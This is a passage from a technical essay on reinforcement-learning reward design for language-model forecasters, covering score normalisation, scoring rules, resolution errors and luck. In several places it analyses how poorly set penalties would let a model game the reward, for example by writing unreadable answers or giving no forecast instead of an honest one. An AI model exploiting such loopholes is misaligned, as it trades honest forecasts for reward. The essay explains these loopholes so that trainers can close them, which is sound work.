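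Roughly half of the first gap comes from invalid forecasts instead, each of which counted as the worst possible forecast. The model trained on the Brier score with division gave 121 of them out of 3,188 forecasts, compared with 3 for the model trained without division. But the versions trained on the logarithmic score had almost equal numbers of invalid forecasts (10 and 13), and the gap between them was just as large. When Ye and colleagues compared only valid forecasts, the differences in score were still significant, but the differences in accuracy were not.

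### What division does to a price forecast

These experiments all concern probabilities. What happens to a point forecast can be derived, on the assumption that the group's forecasts lie much closer to one another than to the outcome. Let *o*ᵢ be one rollout's forecast, *ō* the group's average forecast, *s* the standard deviation of the forecasts and *F* the realised value. With minus the squared error as the reward, subtracting the average leaves

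2(*F* − *ō*)(*o*ᵢ − *ō*) − [(*o*ᵢ − *ō*)² − *s*²].

If the forecasts are close together, the part in square brackets is negligible. The spread of the rewards is then 2|*F* − *ō*| × *s*, and dividing by it gives

sign(*F* − *ō*) × (*o*ᵢ − *ō*)/*s*.

The size of the miss has disappeared. All that remains is whether the price ended above or below the group's average. The table shows this for forecasts of 101, 102 and 103 dollars:

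| Share closes at | Advantages before division | Advantages after division |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | +23.7, +0.7, −24.3 | +1.21, +0.03, −1.24 |
| 108 | −12.3, +0.7, +11.7 | −1.26, +0.07, +1.19 |
| 150 | −96.3, +0.7, +95.7 | −1.23, +0.01, +1.22 |

Before division, a close at 150 pulls the forecast up about eight times as hard as a close at 108. These rare, strong pulls are why squared error moves the forecast to the mean. After division, both closes pull equally hard, so only how often the price closes above or below the forecast matters. At a forecast of 102.0, the price ends above only 46% of the time, so the downward pulls outweigh the upward ones. The forecast falls until the chances are even, which puts it at the median, 100 dollars, instead of the mean the trainer wanted.

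Two dollars may not matter much. For a belief as lopsided as the transit delays in the second section, with a median of 13 minutes and a mean of 42.6, the forecast would fall by more than two thirds. And the same reasoning applies to other scores:

| Reward | Best forecast under the score | Where division leads |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 102.0 | 100 |
| Absolute error | 100 | 100 |
| Absolute error ÷ realised price | 96.1 | 100 |
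| Pinball error set to 90% | 129.2 | 100 |
| Interval score for a 90% interval | 72 to 139 | 90 to 111 |

Division happens to correct the bias of percentage errors, but it defeats the purpose of the pinball error by making its two rates equal, so the model goes back to reporting the median.

Division distorts the interval in a similar way. The large penalty for a miss makes up for misses being rare, but division removes most of the difference in size. If the lower and upper ends of the rollouts' intervals vary independently and by similar amounts, training settles on an interval that contains the price only 40% of the time.

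How far this happens depends on how accurate the assumption is. If the group's forecasts are widely scattered compared with the typical miss, the bracketed part matters, and the point forecast under squared error settles between 100 and 102.0. But Park and colleagues point out that squared error penalises variation between a model's answers to the same question and can suppress it. The assumption may therefore become more accurate as training goes on.

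### When dividing helps

GRPO became popular in mathematics, where the division is easier to justify. Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) show in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* that the division works like an automatic step size. When a model almost always or almost never solves a problem, its rewards vary little and it can safely take a larger step. They prove that this speeds up training under certain conditions. In their experiments on school and competition mathematics, dividing helped a model with 1.5 billion parameters but made no statistically detectable difference to one with 7 billion.

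Their proof assumes that each question has one correct answer. In that case the spread of rewards can't depend on how things turn out, and division only changes how much each question counts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) works out by how much. If *p* is the model's success rate on a problem, training without division maximises the average of *p*, and training with it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √*p*. An extra percentage point of success then counts 2.3 times as much on a problem that the model solves 5% of the time as on one that it solves half the time. Both goals lead to the same place, a model that solves everything. A forecaster has no such place to go, because the same question could have ended differently. (A trainer with a reliable probability to use as the label, instead of a single outcome, would escape the problem.)

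Even with a fixed answer, dividing by the spread of the group's rewards can amplify noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the noise in the update is inversely proportional to the variance of those rewards. Forecasts of 102.00, 102.01 and 102.02 dollars get practically the same advantages as forecasts of 101, 102 and 103, although the one-cent differences probably reflect only random sampling.

For share prices, though, dropping the division lets volatile shares dominate the updates. Turtel and colleagues point out that they could drop it partly because the Brier score for a yes/no question never exceeds 1, and that doing so would be riskier with unbounded numerical losses. Scaling errors by an estimate made on 2 March, as before, also works here. For squared error, the divisor would be the estimated variance of the price, and the best forecast would stay at 102.0.

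### One reward for searching and reporting

The reward trains a rollout's searches as well as its final forecast, so *AlphaBet* measured how much each improved in its main training run, which left out the division and lowered the Brier score from 0.731 to 0.626. Ye and colleagues took the articles that the model had found before and after training and gave them to four models that couldn't search. These models' scores were 0.011 to 0.016 better with the articles found after training. The trained model beat the untrained one by about 0.06 when both had the same articles, and by 0.035 with no articles. Most of the improvement therefore came from turning evidence into probabilities, though the searches also got somewhat better.

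The choice of rollouts to compare also matters. *AlphaBet* asks about the same event on several dates before it resolves, and compares each forecast only with others made on the same date. Otherwise a forecast made a day before the event would score better than one made a month before, simply because more was known. Training on several dates per event gave a Brier score of 0.626, against 0.668 for one date per event with the same number of rollouts. The gain was largest for forecasts more than two weeks ahead.

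One version of the model could also pass notes to itself from one date to the next. It did no better (0.630), perhaps because each date's reward covered only that date's forecast, so the model got no reward for writing a note that improved a later one.

### Unreadable answers and unstable training

Sometimes a rollout contains no usable forecast, because the model runs out of space before giving a number or writes "probably yes" instead. The program still has to give it a reward. In training, Turtel and colleagues gave such answers a Brier penalty of 1.0, the same as for a certain but wrong forecast. In testing, they used 0.25, the penalty for a forecast of 50%.

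The milder penalty for an unreadable answer, 0.25, would be risky in training. Suppose a model says 90% on questions that come true half the time. Its average penalty is 0.41, so an unreadable answer would score better, and training would teach the model to write nonsense instead of saying 50%. Most trainers therefore make an unreadable answer at least as bad as the worst readable one. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a published recipe for training a forecaster, does this by giving malformed answers 0 on a scale where a perfect forecast earns 1.

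| Source | Reward | Worst readable forecast | Unreadable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, in training | Minus Brier score | −1 | −1 |
| Bereket and Leskovec | Logarithmic score | −4.6 | −4.6 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | Logarithmic score | −6.9 | −8 |
| Thinking Machines | 1 minus squared error | 0 | 0 |
| *AlphaBet* | Minus Brier score, several outcomes | −2 | −2, minus up to 1 for bad format |
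| Park and colleagues | Minus squared error of a number | No limit | Lowest reward in the batch |

The last row shows why the penalty for giving no forecast is harder to set for prices. Squared error has no maximum, so there is no worst score to use as the penalty. In the running example, even the best forecast, 102.0, has an average squared error of 425, so with a fixed penalty of 400 the model would score better by giving no forecast than by giving an honest one. For a share twice as volatile, the penalty would have to exceed about 2,000, which would be far larger than the ordinary differences between forecasts for the calmer share. Park and colleagues' rule adapts the penalty to the batch, and a bounded reward avoids the problem altogether.

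Dividing by the group's standard deviation can also hide the differences between forecasts when one answer is unreadable. Suppose three rollouts forecast 98, 103 and 115, and the share closes at 108. If the reward is minus the miss, their advantages after division are −1.30, +1.14 and +0.16. If a fourth rollout is unreadable and gets a reward of −100, the other three advantages become +0.51, +0.63 and +0.59. The model then learns to write a readable number, but almost nothing about which number is better.

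After Turtel and colleagues removed the division, their model gave fewer extreme forecasts but sometimes switched between English and Chinese in mid-sentence or trailed off into fragments. They added penalties for gibberish, stray passages in other languages and missing explanations, and added 100,000 automatically generated questions to the training data. After these changes, both kinds of failure became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

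Their best system took the median of seven forecasts and reached a Brier score of 0.190, compared with 0.215 for the untrained model and 0.202 for OpenAI's o1, a much larger model. The market's prices scored 0.151. They also trained the model on each question only once, in date order, because repeating questions after training on their answers made it overfit badly.

Repetition seems to be less of a problem in the newer recipe, which goes through 1,024 questions twice with 32 forecasts per question. Always answering 50% would earn an average reward of 0.750. With Qwen3.8-27B, the average reward on later events rose from 0.800 to 0.826 in the first pass, dropped to 0.807 halfway through the second, and finished at 0.829. With GLM-5.3, it rose from 0.795 to 0.841 and then 0.848. Because rewards can change this much between checkpoints, small differences between training methods may not mean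 much.

### Same ideal answer, different forecasters

Proper scores are not all equivalent as rewards, even when the algorithm leaves them undistorted. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* compares five of them as rewards for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, using 7,076 training questions and 965 test questions about news events. Only the scoring rule changed, and the algorithm never divided the advantages by their spread.

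Besides the logarithmic and Brier scores, the comparison includes the *spherical score*, which divides the probability given to the actual outcome by the length of the vector of all the forecast probabilities. The other two scores come from the *beta family*, whose settings determine where on the probability scale errors are penalised most. Beta(2,8) emphasises low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) emphasises those near 50%.

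| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

All five scores are highest, on average, for the same honest probability, but they fall at different rates as the forecast moves away from it. The Brier score penalizes a forecast of 1% when the right probability is 5% as much as a forecast of 46% when the right probability is 50%. The logarithmic score penalizes the first error 13 times as much as the second. If a model could give the right probability for every question, training on either score would lead to the same forecasts. But after 200 training steps the model still makes many errors, and the choice of score determines which ones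 the updates correct most strongly.

This fits the poor calibration of the model trained on Beta(8,8). Only 28.5% of the test events happened, so many of the right forecasts were well below 50%, where errors hardly change that score.

The top two rewards, Brier and logarithmic, performed too similarly to rank. The Brier reward did better in the main comparison, 0.1648 to 0.1653, but over three further training runs of each, the logarithmic reward had the better average, 0.1651 to 0.1662. The logarithmic reward also had a lower average calibration error, 0.043 compared with 0.066, although the individual runs overlapped.

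A statistical breakdown of the errors found a more stable difference. Forecasts from the model trained on the Brier score contained more information about the outcome, while those from the model trained on the logarithmic score had less random variation and less overall bias. If this difference is real, the Brier reward should suit a user who can average several forecasts, because averaging reduces random variation but can't add information. The main comparison gives some support for this, since taking the median of five forecasts improved the Brier-trained model's score more (from 0.1648 to 0.1610) than the other model's (from 0.1653 to 0.1627).

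## Fixing the true value: resolution rules and measurement error

Every score compares the forecast with the realised value, so a mistake in the realised value passes straight into the reward. The question about the share asks for its official closing price on 2 June, in dollars, according to the exchange. That is enough on an ordinary day, but a program needs more detail when something unusual happens. Suppose the share would otherwise have closed at 100 dollars:

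| What happens | What a careless lookup finds | What the rule must settle |
|---|---|---|
| The share also trades in London, where prices are in pence | About 7,500 | Which exchange and which currency |
| The company reports good results just after the close | 112, the evening price | Official close or latest trade |
| The exchange suspends trading for the week | Last week's price, or nothing | Last close before the halt or first close after it |
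| The company pays a dividend of 2 dollars | 98 | Whether the dividend counts |
| The company splits each share into two | 50 | How to undo the split |
| A rival buys the company for 130 dollars a share in cash | Nothing | Whether to use the takeover price |
| The company goes bankrupt | Nothing | Whether to use zero or a last price off the exchange |

Because of the split, a perfect forecast of 100 dollars is scored as if it were off by 50 dollars. The squared error is 2,500, about six times the best forecast's average squared error from ordinary price movements. If one question in fifty contained such a mistake, the best forecast under squared error would fall from 102.0 to 101.0 dollars, because the AI would score better by allowing for the program's errors.

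After a two-for-one stock split, data suppliers typically halve the earlier prices so that the chart has no sudden drop. A program that compares a March forecast of 100 with the "adjusted" June price of 50 still gets the wrong answer. It has to double the June price, or take both the March and June prices from the adjusted series and score the percentage change. Many adjusted series also lower past prices to account for dividends, in which case the percentage change includes dividends.

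Discarding companies that leave the exchange makes the reward favor optimism. Suppose the AI forecasts the shares of 100 troubled companies, all trading at 100 dollars. Six go bankrupt and their shares become worthless, while the other 94 behave as in the running example, with a mean of 102.0. The mean for all 100 is 95.9, but a program that drops the six teaches the AI to forecast 102.0. The effect on a 90% interval is much larger. Its lower end should be 0, since more than 5% of the shares end there, but the AI learns to put it at 72. Dropping companies that are taken over instead rewards pessimism, because buyers usually pay more than the market price.

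The same problem can arise whenever a program throws away questions without an outcome, as *FutureWorld* does. Suppose that of 100 planned events, 60 happen on time, 20 don't happen and 20 are postponed. The chance of an event happening on time is 60%, but without the postponed events it looks like 75%.

### Figures that change after publication

A closing price rarely changes after the exchange publishes it, but many economic figures do. The US government publishes its first estimate of GDP growth about a month after the quarter ends, then revises it twice over the next two months and again in later years. If the first estimate is 2.0% and the final one is 2.6%, a forecast of 2.5% is off by 0.5 percentage points when scored against the first estimate and by 0.1 when scored against the final one.

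Using the first release gives the AI its reward sooner, but trains it to predict the statisticians' early estimate. If early estimates tend to be 0.3 points too low when the economy is recovering, the AI will learn to forecast 0.3 points too low in recoveries. The final value is closer to what happened in the economy, but it can take years to arrive, and the statisticians may have changed their definitions by then. The choice depends on what the forecast is for. A bond trader cares about the first release because markets react to it, whereas a finance ministry planning its tax revenue cares more about the later figure.

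Company earnings raise the same choice. Companies often publish two profit figures, one under standard accounting rules and an "adjusted" one that leaves out certain costs, so the question has to specify which one to use. A company may also restate its profit after an accounting scandal. If the rule uses the first release, an AI that detected the false accounts and forecast the real profit gets a lower reward than one that forecast the false figure.

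### When a language model decides what happened

Many questions have no official data series, so a language model has to read the news and decide the outcome. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that resolved 1,499 questions about late 2025 this way. Three agents built on Gemini 3 Pro searched the web for each answer, and an agent built on Opus 4.5 settled disagreements. An expert forecaster then checked 100 of the answers by hand and found four errors: one false "yes", one false "no" and two questions that the system should have annulled. The estimated error rate is about 5%, with a plausible range of 1.6% to 9.8%.

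The expert annulled three of the 100 questions, one of them because a US government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The Gemini agents on their own would have annulled none. They tended to trust search results without checking whether the resolution rule allowed that source. They also had trouble when the absence of news proved little. For example, they got a question wrong about whether the US Treasury would add at least five names linked to Venezuela to its sanctions list, which required searching the list itself.

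Error rates vary widely by subject. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, gave three small or older models the same news articles and had them resolve 1,189 questions from Kalshi. A weighted vote of the three was right 83% of the time, compared with 59% for always answering "no". It was right on 93% of the 30 financial questions, but only 67% of the 21 on economics and 58% of the 50 on companies.

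Adding more models helped little because they often made the same mistakes. When DeepSeek V3 was wrong, Llama 3.3 was also wrong 77% of the time. Letting the models debate lowered accuracy to 76%, since confident models led others to drop correct answers. Accuracy rose to 98% on the 47% of questions where all three models agreed and were most confident. A trainer could use only those questions, but these are likely the ones with clear, well-reported outcomes, so the AI would get little practice on the rest.

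People disagree about outcomes too. On Polymarket, anyone can dispute a proposed outcome, and holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on the disputes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, found 558 disputed events among about 140,000. In one market, with more than $200 million in trades, people bet on whether Ukraine's President Zelenskyy would wear a suit before July 2025. He attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and traders protested when token holders voted "no". In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the US and Iran stalled over whether an interim agreement counted as a "permanent" end to hostilities. Nine token holders controlled half of the voting power, according to Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*.

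The best language model that Wen and colleagues tested agreed with the final ruling in 90% of 259 disputed markets, though the voters who made those rulings may have been wrong. A trainer can't easily remove questions that will be disputed in advance. Given only the rules and dates, the best model identified which markets would end in a dispute 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Disputes are rare enough that they probably do little harm to training as a whole.

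Even a low error rate changes the best forecast for unlikely events. The expert in the first study found two reversed answers in 100. If a resolver reverses 2% of answers at random, an event with a 1% chance is recorded as a "yes" about 3% of the time, so a proper score teaches the AI to forecast 3%. These errors don't average out, because a reversal can only raise a "no" or lower a "yes", and nearly all the true outcomes here are "no".

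### Errors that average out

With a numerical quantity, errors can go in both directions. Suppose the recorded value is *F* = *T* + *e*, where *T* is the true value and *e* is an error that averages zero and is unrelated to the truth and to the forecast *o*. Then

average of (*F* − *o*)² = average of (*T* − *o*)² + variance of *e*.

The remaining term, 2(*T* − *o*)*e*, averages zero. If the program's record of the share price is equally likely to be 5 dollars too high or 5 dollars too low, the average squared error rises by 25 whatever the forecast is. It rises from 425 to 450 for a forecast of 102.0 and from 429 to 454 for a forecast of 100. The best forecast is still 102.0, though the AI needs more questions to learn it.

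Absolute error lacks this protection because it trains the AI to report the median of the recorded values, which can be far from the true value even when the measurement errors average zero. Patton (2011) calculated the size of this gap for a share's volatility in *Volatility forecast comparison using imperfect volatility proxies*.

The target here is the variance of the share's return on a given day, which nobody can observe even afterwards. A common substitute, or *proxy*, is the square of that day's return. If returns average zero, the squared return equals the variance on average. The share in the running example has a daily standard deviation of about 2.5%, so its variance is about 6.25 squared percentage points. If returns follow a normal curve, half of them lie within 1.69% of zero, so half of the squared returns are below 2.84. This median is only 45% of the true variance, and a minority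 of large moves brings the average up to 6.25. An AI rewarded for low absolute error would therefore report the median, 2.84. Anyone who relied on that figure would put the share's annual volatility at 27% instead of 40%.

The table shows the best forecast under several measures, as a multiple of the true variance. "Fat tails" means extreme returns are more common than under a normal curve. The last two columns replace the squared daily return with realised variance, calculated from half-hour or five-minute returns.

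| Measure of error | Daily return, normal | Daily return, fat tails | Half-hour returns | Five-minute returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| QLIKE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Absolute error | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Squared difference of square roots | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Squared difference of logarithms | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Squared error ÷ squared forecast | 3.00 | 6.00 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

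*QLIKE* is *F*/*o* + ln *o*, where lower is better. Apart from the sign and terms that don't involve the forecast, it is the ratio score 1 + ln(*F*/*o*) − *F*/*o* from the second section. QLIKE and squared error both belong to the family *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*)*g*′(*o*). In that formula, the realised value *F* appears only once, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the forecast *o*. Averaging over the measurement error therefore replaces *F* with its mean, which is the true variance. Patton proved that, under mild conditions, only scores from this family always rank two forecasts the same way with an unbiased proxy as with the truth.

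*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (Holzmann and Klar, 2021) extends the result from the mean to other averages, such as the mean of the square, and to ratios of them. It also shows that a good proxy makes it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better. The gain can be large. Under Patton's assumptions, the squared daily return typically differs from the variance by 1.4 times the variance, compared with about 0.16 times for the five-minute version.

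Those assumptions are favourable because they keep volatility constant during the day and rule out sudden jumps in price. Under a more complicated model of share prices, the biases were much larger. Many shares also trade too rarely to give reliable five-minute returns. Two scores from the family can also rank two imperfect forecasts differently. On ten years of IBM returns, a formula that gives recent days more weight scored better than a plain 60-day average under QLIKE but slightly worse under squared error.

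Squared error is also sensitive to occasional large errors in the recorded value. If a misplaced decimal point makes 1% of the recorded share prices ten times too high, the mean of the recorded prices rises from 102.0 to 111.2 dollars, but the median only moves from 100 to 100.3. Absolute error is therefore the safer choice for a source that is nearly always exact but occasionally far off. Volatility forecasts need QLIKE or squared error to avoid the bias, so *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) instead makes the proxy less sensitive to extreme returns.

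### Distributions that include the measurement error

Measurement error that averages zero doesn't change the best point forecast under squared error, but it does change the best distribution. Suppose the AI's belief about tomorrow's temperature and the thermometer's error each have a standard deviation of 1°C. The AI's honest 90% interval for the true temperature extends 1.6°C either side of the mean. But the forecast is scored against the thermometer reading, which varies more than the temperature, so the interval with the best expected score extends 2.3°C either side.

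Ferro (2017), in *Measuring forecast performance in the presence of observation error*, pointed out that proper scores favour good forecasts of the observations over good forecasts of the truth. A forecaster who is worse at predicting the truth can even score better. Scores also depend on the quality of the measurements, so a new thermometer can make a forecaster seem to improve.

Ferro's remedy is an *error-corrected* score, which on average equals the score the forecast would have earned against the true value. One version corrects a score that uses only the forecast's mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*:

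ln *σ*² + [(*F* − *μ*)² − *v*]/*σ*²,

where *v* is the variance of the measurement error and lower is better. The correction is right on average but could be dangerous in training. Suppose one rollout claims a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, another gives the honest 1 degree, and both miss the reading by half a degree. The honest rollout scores −0.75 and the overconfident one −80, a huge reward for a lucky hit. On average the overconfident rollout would do far worse, at 95 against 1, but a training batch could easily contain a few such hits.

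In a safer method, the AI reports its belief about the true temperature, and the program widens that distribution by the thermometer's known error before scoring it against the reading. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) shows that any proper score then rewards an honest forecast of the true value. Scores from a good thermometer and a bad one still can't be compared directly, but this doesn't matter when the algorithm compares rollouts on the same question. *Forecast score distributions with imperfect observations* (2018) takes a third approach, treating the true value as a hidden variable behind the recorded one.

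All these methods require the trainer to know how large the measurement errors are. Recorded values can also vary less than the true ones. If statisticians fill gaps in their early GDP data with typical values, the first release will vary less than the final figure, and the best interval for the first release will be narrower.

### A source that is wrong in one direction

If a source records prices 2 dollars too high on average, the best forecast under squared error is 104 dollars instead of 102. More data doesn't remove this bias. Over 10,000 independent questions, random variation in the average outcome shrinks to about 20 cents, but the AI still learns to forecast the source's recorded prices, which remain 2 dollars too high on average, and it does so more and more precisely.

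A language model that resolves questions can be biased in the same way. Suppose it answers "no" whenever it finds no report of an event, and so misses one in five of the obscure events that do happen. It will then record a "yes" for only 24% of obscure events that have a 30% chance, and the forecaster will learn to forecast 24%. Having several models vote won't fix this if they all search the same news. If the forecaster and the resolver are versions of the same model, they may also misread a rule in the same way, and the reward will reinforce the misreading.

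The choice of source can matter even when every source looks reputable. Ramon and colleagues measured the error that comes from arbitrarily choosing the reference data used to check seasonal wind forecasts, and warned against choosing it that way. Comparing two sources can show that they disagree, but not which one is right.

The most direct check is to have a person establish the true value for a random sample of questions. Bosse and colleagues needed an average of 13 minutes per question, or about 22 hours for 100. If the sample shows a consistent error of 2 dollars, the program can subtract it, unless someone is causing the error by interfering with the source, because that person could change the size of the error at any time. Checking cannot establish the true value of a quantity such as volatility.

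Ordinary testing won't reveal the bias if the test outcomes come from the same source as the training outcomes. An AI that has learned to forecast 24% for events with a 30% chance will look perfectly calibrated, because the source records 24% of them as "yes".

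## Luck in the outcome: how little one result says about a forecast

A closing price recorded correctly to the cent can still be poor evidence of which forecast was good. A better data source reduces measurement error but cannot remove outcome noise, such as the effect of a factory fire in April on a price that was forecast in March. This noise accounts for most of a share's movement over three months.

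### How often the worse forecast wins

Under the belief in the running example, the best forecast for squared error is 102.0 dollars, with an average squared error of 425. A forecast of 115 dollars has an average of 593, which is 40% higher. But 34% of the time, the share closes above 108.5 dollars, so 115 is closer to the closing price and the program gives the worse forecast the higher reward.

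The same happens with probabilities. The right forecast for a fair die landing on six is 1/6, but a forecast of 100% earns more reward if the die lands on six. Amit Levy points out in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a forecast of 1/6 never earns the maximum reward.

Correct probabilities can also look wrong to viewers. Suppose a broadcaster shows each team's chance of winning an American football game, the chances are always right, and the game starts at 50%. Each team wins half of all such games, and its chance must pass 67% on the way to each win. A team that reaches 67% goes on to win two thirds of the time, so it must reach 67% in three quarters of all games and lose after doing so in one quarter. The same is true of the other team, so in half of all evenly matched games the loser was at some point a two-to-one favourite. *A Paradox of Blown Leads* (Pipping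 and Wyner, 2025) discusses this pattern.

A proper or consistent score guarantees only that the best forecast gets the highest reward on average. Suppose the model forecasts a closing price of 100 dollars, but the forecast that minimizes expected squared error is 102 dollars. Each outcome moves the forecast in proportion to the difference between the closing price and 100 dollars, which averages 2 dollars but has a standard deviation of 20.6 dollars. The average difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 400 independent questions. Sampling more rollouts per question doesn't solve this, because the program scores them all against the same closing price.

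### Why a small skill takes 1,600 forecasts to see

Suppose a share's quarterly return has a standard deviation of 20%, and a skilled forecaster can foresee a part of it with a standard deviation of 2%. That part is only 1% of the variance, since 0.02² is 1% of 0.20². Compare this forecaster with someone who always forecasts a return of zero. If *s* is the part that the skilled forecaster foresees and *u* is the rest, the return is *s* + *u*. The skilled forecaster's squared error is *u*² and the other's is (*s* + *u*)², so the gain from skill is

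(*s* + *u*)² − *u*² = *s*² + 2*su*.

The term *s*² averages 0.0004. The term 2*su* averages zero, but its standard deviation is 2 × 0.02 × 0.199, or about 0.008, which is 20 times the average gain. A single forecast from the skilled forecaster is closer to the outcome than a forecast of zero only 51.6% of the time.

Averaging over *n* independent forecasts divides the standard deviation by √*n*. Researchers commonly treat a gap of two standard errors as significant. The expected gain of 0.0004 equals two standard errors, or 2 × 0.008/√*n*, when *n* is 1,600. Even then, the measured gain will fall short of the threshold about half the time, because luck is as likely to lower it as to raise it. A tester who wants an 80% chance of detecting the skill needs about 3,200 forecasts.

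| Standard deviation of the foreseen part | Share of the variance | Forecasts needed for a gap of two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.25% | 6,400 |
| 2% | 1% | 1,600 |
| 4% | 4% | 390 |
| 10% | 25% | 56 |

With one share and one forecast per quarter, 1,600 forecasts would take 400 years.

### Why 100 shares are not 100 forecasts

A tester could forecast 100 shares each quarter and hope to finish in four years. But shares tend to rise and fall together. Suppose the unforeseeable parts of any two shares' returns have a correlation of 0.3, and the AI forecasts the same rise for all 100 shares because it expects interest rates to fall. If the market rises because a war ends, all 100 forecasts look good at once. The 100 shares are then worth only

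100/(1 + 99 × 0.3) = 3.3

independent forecasts. Adding more shares hardly helps, because the number can never exceed 1/0.3. At this rate the test would take about 120 years.

The problem is smaller if the AI has different reasons for each share. A rise in the whole market then helps its forecasts of rises and hurts its forecasts of falls, so much of the luck cancels. The correlation between the gains on two shares is roughly the correlation between their forecasts times the correlation between the unforeseeable parts of their outcomes. If the forecasts have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 shares give about as much information as 6 independent forecasts. Forecasting the same share every day adds little, because three-month forecasts made on consecutive days cover almost the same period.

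Forecasts of different events can also miss for the same reason. Alexander (2026) notes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that top forecasters, human and AI, gave only a 5% chance in the summer that AI would solve a Millennium Problem in 2026. (These are famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.) AI did solve one. That miss alone is weak evidence against the forecasters, because events with a 5% chance should happen one time in 20. Alexander also links to a long list of other forecasts that underestimated AI progress. The list is stronger evidence, but not as strong as its length suggests, because one mistaken belief about the pace of AI could explain most of the misses.

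### Professional forecasters against bots

In Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions. In summer 2026, the professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The table gives the bot team's score against the professionals, where 0 means the teams did equally well.

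| Season | Bot team's score | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which means that if the teams were equally good, luck would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points in either direction 93.5% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 93.5% chance they are equally good. The p-value implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data fit anything from a 6.6-point lead for the professionals to a 6-point lead for the bots. To confirm a true gap of 0.26 points, Metaculus would need about 600 times as many questions.

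"Statistically indistinguishable" therefore means that the test didn't show which team was better. To show that the teams are practically equal, a tester would have to set beforehand the largest gap that counts as negligible, then collect enough questions for the whole interval to fit within that limit. The summer interval would not fit within a limit of 5 points. But it rules out a gap as large as the 20 points of a year earlier, so the result is good evidence that the bots have closed much of the gap.

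The answer can also depend on whether the tester counts wins or averages scores. In the spring season, the professionals did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, which would be very unlikely if each team had an even chance on every question. Metaculus explains that the average scores were close because many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The average is the better guide to accuracy, because a less accurate forecast can win more often. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 99% beats a forecast of 90% nine times out of ten, but under the logarithmic score it loses so heavily the tenth time that its average is worse. The bots led by 3.47 points on the 21 questions with continuous numerical answers, but that is far too few questions to show that bots are better at forecasting numbers.

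In other comparisons, the best AI forecasters also performed about as well as top humans. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July, found that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. In September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). The Cup has only about fifty questions, so a single win is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the other two results.

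The best AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions about events in the next few months. Individual professionals still have a slight edge in FutureEval, where four of the ten beat every bot in the summer. The experts Alexander spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a market crash.

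### More questions, or the same questions

The most direct way to reduce the effect of luck is to use more questions. Software can write and resolve them at little expense, but a thousand questions about the same election still depend largely on one event. Questions that resolve sooner provide independent outcomes faster, although an AI that forecasts next week well may not do as well on next quarter.

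Comparing two forecasters takes far fewer questions when both answer the same ones. The test of the skilled forecaster against the one who always forecasts zero needs 1,600 shared questions, but it would need about 160,000 for each forecaster if they answered different questions. Large price movements in a quarter raise both forecasters' errors, and subtracting one error from the other removes most of this shared luck. GRPO gets the same benefit in training by comparing rollouts on the same question.

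A comparison between two forecasts is fair only if both use information from the same date. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared 527 forecasters on ForecastBench with market prices for the same questions. The market was significantly more accurate than 442 of them, and no forecaster was demonstrably more accurate than the market. Dominus says the comparison uses the price that the forecasters saw, but the calculation uses the price from the day their forecasts were due, ten days later. The newer prices had an average Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084 for the older ones, so some of the market's advantage comes from its later information.

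Testing many forecasters also makes it more likely that some will look better than the market by luck. Two entries looked significantly better than the market before Dominus corrected for the number of tests: an AI system from the company Cassi and the median forecast of the superforecasters. But 90 entries were not clearly worse than the market, and if all 90 were exactly as good as the market, about two would look significantly better by chance.

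The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in 2024, before most of the AI systems existed, so the two groups largely answered different questions. The institute adjusts for how hard each question was, but warns that the comparison becomes less reliable as time passes. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that nobody has established whether the top systems forecast independently or mainly combine market prices. The objection is fair, though Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasts.

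### Replacing the outcome with a steadier label

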